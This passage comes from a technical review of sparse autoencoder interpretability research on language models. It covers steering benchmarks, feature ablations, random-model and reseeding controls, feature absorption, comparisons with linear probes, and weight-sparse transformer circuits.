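An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for both relevance and fluency scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, even with 2 for both relevance and fluency, which would give it an ordinary average of 1.33.

The table shows average detection scores over all four layers and average steering scores over the two layers of each model.

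| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (20 concepts only) | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
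| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | Uses the feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, reselected | Uses the feature that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to classify the examples | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the passage contains the concept.

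An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so the SAE average of about 0.165 means at most one steered answer in six met all three requirements, even partly. With prompting, at least half of the 9B model's answers did. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training doesn't explain why SAE features also did worse than difference-in-means, which only subtracts one average from another.

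Poor labels explain much of the detection result. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated their examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. In many cases, the SAE contained a feature that tracked the concept much better than the one with the matching label. But steering with these features worked slightly worse than steering with the ones chosen by label. The gap between detection and steering was wider for the linear probe, which had nearly the best detection score in the table and the worst steering score. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at making the model write about it, whether or not the direction comes from an SAE.

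### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench because many of the features used for steering have little effect on the output. They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which directly affect the tokens it writes.

Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most, calculated from the weights as in VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate

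P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

where r is the token's rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. V is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the output score is roughly the probability that the feature gives to its best token. The "hair" feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0.

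A feature from layer 8 has the opposite profile. It is active on "primary" and its listed tokens are forms of that word, which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When the researchers steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "primary" would accurately describe what activates this feature but would mislead readers about the effect of steering with it.

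In random samples of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third. In between, both scores were usually low. Few features scored high on both.

The researchers then steered with the sampled features and counted how often the listed tokens appeared in 20 tokens of new text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This result partly follows from the definition of the output score, which already measures whether amplifying a feature makes its listed tokens likely. Still, the score is a quick way to predict the result of steering on other prompts, since it needs only one short run of the model.

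A rerun of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B gave a more independent test. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper reports an improvement of two to three times, but the higher figure comes from comparing the filtered scores with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The gains over the rerun's own unfiltered scores were 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

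Their scores are also not directly comparable with AxBench's, because they used a different judge and different instructions, and averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. The harmonic mean is 0 for each answer, but 1.2 if the ratings are first averaged to 1, 1 and 2. Averaging first can never lower the score, so it may partly explain why even the unfiltered features did better than in AxBench.

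In addition, filtering drops every concept whose feature has a low output score, while the scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover all the concepts. Filtering shows which features are good for steering, but the SAE may not have a suitable feature for the particular concept someone needs.

### Deleting the feature for one word

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what features contribute at their normal strength by ablating features that each represent a single word and its variants. The obvious prediction is that ablating such a feature should lower the logit of its word.

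The researchers chose features whose direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. They ran each model on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted the feature's contribution wherever it was active, and measured the change in that token's logit. As a control, they ablated other features with similar activations. Ablating the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the control features in 178 of the 208 layers tested.

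| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose token roughly kept its rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
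| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

For the last column, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at the SAE's layer by the final matrix and ranked the tokens. A token "kept its rank" if its position number no more than doubled after ablation. For example, a token that had been 40th had to stay 80th or better.

The effects were consistent but small. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, ablation lowered the logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 reduces a token's odds by about 23%. Early ablations caused about seven times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as late ones did. The effect also varied with the kind of word. Across the models, 58% of features for numbers changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 13% of features for ordinary nouns.

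The test is also limited because it records the word's logit only where the feature is active, which in early layers is mostly at the word itself. The word after "dog" is rarely "dog" again, so a lower logit there doesn't show that the model would fail to predict "dog" where it belongs. Some drop is also expected simply because the features' directions resemble the token's embedding. Cho and colleagues checked this with controls that were equally close to an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine comparisons.

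They conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family. The Llama Scope figures are weak evidence for this because the table includes them only for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, so the difference may come from the models. The two rows for Gemma 3 1B are more convincing because they compare SAE families within the same model. The token kept its rank for 91% of Gemma Scope features but only 68% of BatchTopK features, which come from SAEs that keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens.

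The number of single-token features found depends on the method. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that they are about 46 times as common in the first layer with Gemma Scope as with Llama Scope. But they are hard to identify by their activations in Llama Scope, because the switch from TopK to a fixed threshold changed those activations. Cho and colleagues looked at directions instead and found 2,872 in Llama Scope's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

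### Concepts and operations

Steering adds the same vector in every context, but the later layers can turn it into different changes in the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much these changes vary in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. For three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in every token's logit. They then compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which averages close to 1 if a feature always affects the same tokens in the same proportions.

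The researchers expected value-like features, which carry a fixed piece of information such as the country a city is in, to differ from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that followed the same phrase earlier. If ablating a copying feature makes "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another, the two changes are almost perpendicular, even though the feature supported copying both times.

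To find pointer-like features, the researchers looked for features active on at least 90% of the examples in four tasks: copying, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules, and translation. Ablating nine of them from one SAE reduced accuracy on the word-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. However, of 239 selections across the tasks and SAEs, only three had an effect with one consistent direction, and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. The effects of the rest were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined.

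The value-like features came from a method that selects the features needed to change a city's country in the model's answer. Of the 10,632 with enough data to analyse, about 19% had effects with some low-dimensional structure, but only 25, or 0.2%, had a single consistent direction. This may understate how consistent real country features are. In one SAE, the method selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and many probably have little to do with countries. The analysis also covers the whole vocabulary, so a feature could reliably lower "France" and still not count as consistent because its effects on other words vary.

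### Effects calculated from weights

The studies above had to run the model to measure a feature's effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to predict it from weights alone. They multiplied a feature's encoder weights by the token embeddings to find which tokens should activate it. To find the tokens it should promote, they applied the same calculation as VocabProj to its decoder direction. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in both spelling and embedding and a few tokens scored much higher than the rest.

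About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic by the decoder measure. These percentages depend on cutoffs that the researchers set using the median of one layer. The pattern across layers changed less when they varied the cutoffs. Semantic features were common in Gemma's first and last layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last, while the encoder measure showed the reverse.

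The difference arises because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to calculate logits, while Llama uses separate matrices. In Gemma's early layers, a coherent list of "promoted" tokens may therefore just repeat the tokens that activate the feature. This would explain the "primary" feature, whose listed tokens suggested an effect that steering did not produce.

Liu and Deng also ablated semantic features on the prompts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the logit of the feature's top token changed more than when they ablated a comparable non-semantic feature. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, far larger than the averages Cho and colleagues found. The studies selected features differently, but one likely reason for the gap is that Cho and colleagues averaged over every place where a feature was active, including many where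 it was only weakly active. Liu and Deng counted changes in either direction, so their comparison doesn't show that the features always promote the token.

Some features mainly affect attention, a role that neither list of tokens would reveal. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next layer's attention heads to identify features that should change which tokens a head reads from. Ablating these features changed the relevant attention more than ablating comparable features did, by a median factor of at least 43 for features at the token doing the reading and at least 9 for features at the token being read.

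### How far a label can be trusted

If bad labels were the main reason for the poor AxBench results, better labels should make SAE features more useful. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this on Gemma 2 9B with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They matched features to tags such as "baseball" by how well a feature's activity predicted the tag. They removed features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Because the test used only the best matches, typical features may not steer as well.

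The feature that most closely matches a concept is not always the best one for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores gave worse steering than was possible. Features with directions similar to that of a probe for the target behaviour often worked about as well, which suggests that feature splitting had divided the useful information among several features.

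A label based on activating text is therefore a reasonable first guess about when a feature will be active, though the AxBench detection scores show that the guess is often poor. The label is a much weaker guide to what the model will write if someone amplifies the feature. Evidence about the output makes predicting this more reliable, especially in late layers, but the effect can still differ from the label. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its list of promoted tokens, but when they steered with it, the model kept writing "lenses".

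## Control tests: untrained models, repeated runs and missing activations

A feature with a convincing explanation may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. One way to check is to train SAEs on an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026).

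### Pythia models with random weights

The experiment compared the trained version of each model with four others. Two re-randomised versions replace each learned weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. "Step 0" is the model as EleutherAI saved it before training. The control keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appears.

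| Version | Layer weights | Token embeddings | Explanation scores, Pythia-6.9B | Variety of tokens that activate a feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Above chance | Grows with depth |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Learned | Similar to trained | Low |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random but fixed | Similar to trained | Low |
| Step 0 | Random | Random but fixed | Similar to trained | Low |
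| Control | Learned | New noise at every token | Near chance | High |

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream and sampled 100 features from each SAE. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation of each feature, then tested the explanations with a method called fuzzing. In this test, the same model received passages with certain tokens marked and had to classify, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens activated the feature.

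The random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models got larger, and in Pythia-6.9B their scores overlapped. The SAEs reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's, and much better than the control's. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models checked.

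Another standard measure, the share of next-token loss that an SAE recovers, is not useful for random models because they predict so badly that replacing their activations makes no meaningful difference to the loss.

One measure, the entropy of a feature's activations over tokens, did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, the group added up the activation on each distinct token in its top examples and calculated how widely the total was spread. The entropy is 0 if the total falls on one token and 2 bits if it is split equally among four. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

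Features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations appeared only in the trained model. For example, a feature in layer 8 of the trained model is active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. In the untrained (step 0) version of Pythia-6.9B, a feature in layer 12 is active on "trainers", whether the passage is about shoes or patient simulation software.

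A high average score can come largely from features for single words, which an SAE can find in any network that gives each word a consistent vector. Such features can still matter in a trained model. Cho and colleagues showed by ablation that many of them affect the output, which an explanation score cannot establish.

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why random networks yield interpretable features. The first is that language already has a sparse structure, with only a few of many possible properties present at a time, and random layers preserve that structure. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties and D holds their directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z.

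The other hypothesis is that random layers create or strengthen the sparse structure. In a toy experiment, the group passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random MLP. SAEs needed far less activity to represent the sparse data than the noise before this step, but nearly the same amount for both afterwards. The group found some support for each hypothesis and left open which matters more in transformers.

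### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in four ways. The first was ordinary training. The "frozen decoder" version kept the feature directions at their random starting values. The "frozen encoder" version kept the weights that read each feature at their random starting values, but training could still adjust the thresholds. The "soft-frozen decoder" version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

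| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of explanations (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Classification from one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

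The last row is the most troubling, because intervention tests are supposed to be harder to pass than explanation tests. The researchers copied selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. But a training procedure chose which features to copy, and with so many to choose from, it may be able to assemble a successful edit from features that mean little individually.

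The soft-frozen features still had plenty of room to learn, so their results are less damaging to SAEs than the word "frozen" suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse than full training at reconstruction and editing. They matched or nearly matched it at classification from one feature, probably because some of the 73,728 features will fit almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

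### Repeating the training with another seed

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too. Bricken and colleagues had compared features across two transformers, but Paulo and Belrose kept the model, the data and its order fixed and changed only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights.

The features of two SAEs come in no particular order, so the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 from one SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2 from the other, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

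To compare separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers matched their features twice, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In two SAEs with 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, they reported 30%, using larger SAEs with about 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

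Many, but not all, of the unshared features had poor explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of foreign words. A single training run therefore misses features that people would want on a map.

Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries, which researchers use to make a map more complete, reduced it. ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in both runs. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every Gemma Scope SAE from the same seed, so some of the similarity between features in two Gemma Scope SAEs may come from the shared starting point.

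In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one would appear in another run. They did this across several models, layers and types of SAE. The stable features, those likely to recur, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Most of the unstable ones were rarely active, responded to superficial patterns in the text, and had little effect individually.

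They also found that unstable features are more than noise. Together, these features cover low-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs, but each SAE divides a subspace into different features. In an artificial dataset with known features, SAEs recovered such a subspace but not the same individual features. This supports the suggestion by Bhalla and colleagues that two SAEs can cut one curve into different sections. It also makes the low overlap less alarming, because a list of features can change while much of what it describes stays the same.

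*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so reproducibility needs its own test. Anyone making a map can train several SAEs and report how often each feature recurs, although a recurring feature could still be one that a random model would produce.

### A "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

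A stable, well-explained feature can still fail to activate on inputs that match its description. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *A is for Absorption* using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has an objective answer for every word.

They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that stated the first letters of a few words and then asked for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". They recorded the residual stream at that word, and a linear probe could predict the first letter from this vector. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe for each letter.

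In one layer 3 SAE from Gemma Scope, feature 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", a word that the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

The researchers checked whether feature 1085 supplied the missing information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" its activation was about five times as large as feature 6510's usually is, so it added about as much along the probe's direction as feature 6510 usually does. Ablating it hurt the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

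This is feature absorption, a term that Chanin and colleagues introduced. The sparsity penalty encourages it for the same reason that it favours a single feature for "the in physics". Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "the word short" is (0, 1), so that the model represents "sun" as (1, 0) and "short" as (1, 1). An SAE has two ways to rebuild them both exactly:

| Word | Separate features | L1 penalty | After absorption | L1 penalty |
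| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sun | "Starts with S" at 1 | 1 | "Starts with S" at 1 | 1 |
| short | "Starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | Combined feature at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The combined feature points along (0.71, 0.71). It gives a lower penalty with no reconstruction error, so training leads to it, and the "starts with S" feature stops activating on "short". Replacing the L1 penalty with a count of active features doesn't prevent this, because the count also falls from two to one.

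The group showed the same thing with four artificial features and an SAE with exactly four entries. The SAE learned all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only alongside another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly even though all of the letter's main features were inactive. They counted a word as a case of absorption if ablating one other feature, whose direction was slightly similar to the probe's, had a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that met these conditions. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some of their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser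 SAEs.

The count is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature is only weakly active. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

Absorption is hard to notice from a feature's page. The strongest examples all start with S, and the page doesn't list the words the feature misses. This matters most if someone wants to use a feature to detect something such as deception, since the feature could fail to activate in some of the cases it was meant to catch.

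### SAE probes and ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features as detectors on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. Most of their experiments used 16 or 128 features from Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They compared the results with those of five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained directly on the model's activations.

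With so many classifiers, one will look best on some tasks by luck. The group therefore chose methods as someone would in practice, picking the one that did best on each task's validation data and recording its result on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added.

When training data was plentiful, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The group expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a few meaningful features might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. But SAE probes gave no consistent advantage with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data.

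A feature's label can be misleading. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature was active on the English phrase but not on the French one, so it tracked particular words rather than the concept in its label.

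An earlier comparison by Anthropic had slightly favoured SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result by taking each feature's highest activation across all the tokens of a passage. With this method, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. After the group gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

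Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a task closer to practical safety work. They trained detectors for harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on requests unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team described as very effective and needing little compute. Because of this and related results, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", though Google did publish Gemma Scope 2.

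These comparisons are consistent with the detection results on AxBench, but they test a use for which SAEs have an inherent disadvantage. An ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples and uses the whole activation, whereas an SAE's features are learned without information about the task, and its reconstruction loses information. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a list of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. Their results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as detectors when labels are available, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real.

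### Matryoshka SAEs

Some researchers think better training could fix these problems. Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by changing the loss to include the reconstruction errors of nested groups of features, from the first few up to the full dictionary. Each group must therefore reconstruct the activations as well as it can without the features outside it.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest group contains only "starts with S". If that feature is active on "short", it reconstructs (1, 0) and leaves a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption would reduce the L1 penalty by 0.59 before multiplying by λ. With λ at 0.1, that lowers the loss by only 0.059, while the extra error raises it by 1. Training therefore keeps the general feature active. The paper that introduced the design reports less absorption than in standard SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction.

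Independent tests have found less improvement on other measures. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built from eight types of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, ranging from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka. Newer types did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group adds that reconstruction loss, which newer designs have improved, may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is in practice.

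Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. However, the features in this test occurred independently, and Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle general features that contain specific ones, so the test doesn't measure what they were designed to improve.

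Work on the problem continues. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes another design for learning hierarchies of features and evaluates it with the first-letter task.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Another reply is that detecting known concepts is the wrong test for SAEs. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE needs none, and researchers who read its features may notice a concept they didn't have in mind, as happened with the feature for base64-encoded readable text. On this view, it doesn't matter if a probe detects the concept better once someone has identified it.

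Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. They read the mismatched sentences, and many of the labels looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they used a punctuation feature to find that the AI passages were more likely to end in a full stop, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about writing style.

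The group also made both discoveries with ordinary logistic regression. For the second dataset, they ran the classifier over a lot of unrelated text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they tried this only after they had learned from the SAE what to look for. A fair comparison would give each method to people who didn't know the answer and count the real problems they found. Logistic regression also yields one direction per task, while an SAE can separate several influences on the same answer, an advantage that Kantamneni and colleagues recognise.

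The discovery argument therefore holds despite the probing results, but the other control tests limit it. A feature found by browsing an SAE might also appear in a model with random weights, or might not reappear when the SAE is retrained, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing. Its label may also be wrong. In recognising places in Italy, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automated explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for Italy would not have found it.

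## Small models read through their weights: sparse training and parameter decomposition

An SAE is a second network, so some of the failures in the control tests may come from the SAE rather than the language model it describes. Two groups have instead tried to read a model's own weights directly. OpenAI trained models with so few nonzero weights that a person can follow the connections. Goodfire took an ordinary model and split its weight matrices into simple pieces. Anthropic had already tried to build models with one meaning per neuron and given up, for a reason that is also relevant to OpenAI's project.

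### One neuron, four features

Superposition, the overlapping of features, cannot be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried an activation function called SoLU (softmax linear unit), which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that only a few are strongly active at once. Bricken and colleagues limited models to one active neuron at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but polysemantic neurons still appeared.

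They explain the result with a toy model. Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, so it can make only two different predictions. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct token.

| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
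| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 1/4 for each token | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| A | A with certainty | 1/3 each for B, C and D | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | 1/2 each for A and B | 1/2 each for C and D | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, even though the features don't overlap, because a neuron that is on half the time gives the rest of the model more information than one that is on a quarter of the time. The result depends on how common the features are. If A occurred in half of all texts and the others in a sixth each, a neuron for A alone would have the lower loss, at 0.55 compared with 0.61 for a neuron for A and B. But most features of real text are rare, so a neuron can usually reduce the loss by responding to more of them.

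Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model, because language models minimise cross-entropy. Sparse autoencoders minimise squared error instead, and with that loss a monosemantic unit can do at least as well as a polysemantic one.

### Python models with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections rather than the number of active neurons. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so training is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

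The models are small transformers, typically with eight layers, that the group trained on Python code written by other language models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough. The group started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. They also mildly limited activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero. A separate dense table adds word-pair statistics directly to the logits, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise them.

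To look for circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because sets use ".add" and strings use "+=".

A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one entry of an attention head's internal vectors, or one place where a layer reads or writes a single entry of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. For each task, the researchers gave every node a switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. Switching a node off means fixing its activation at its average over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

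Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

### How the model closes a quotation

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
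2. A later attention head uses the "quotation mark" signal to decide where to read from. If the opening mark has an attention score of 5, for example, and nine other tokens have a score of 0, the head puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of its attention on the mark.
3. The head copies the "double or single" signal from there to the last token. In this example it writes about +0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one, and the sign decides which closing mark the model predicts.

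The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, but the task uses only 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes responded to just one thing across all the training data, but others did not.

A circuit for nested lists was a harder test of the researchers' understanding of the model, because it implied that the model would make particular mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. A later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. But the average also depends on length. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, while two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single bracket in 10 tokens.

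Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists as if they were flat, and to treat a flat list as nested when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Both predictions were correct. The long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the complete model, and dense models of similar ability. Predicting the results of new interventions is the most demanding requirement on Shi and colleagues' scale, so these correct predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size.

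Each of these accounts took a researcher about a day, and the group chose the three tasks because their circuits looked simple. For the nested lists, they also removed some nodes that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. They describe the circuit that tracks a variable's type only in outline. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place again.

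### What remains of the 2023 argument

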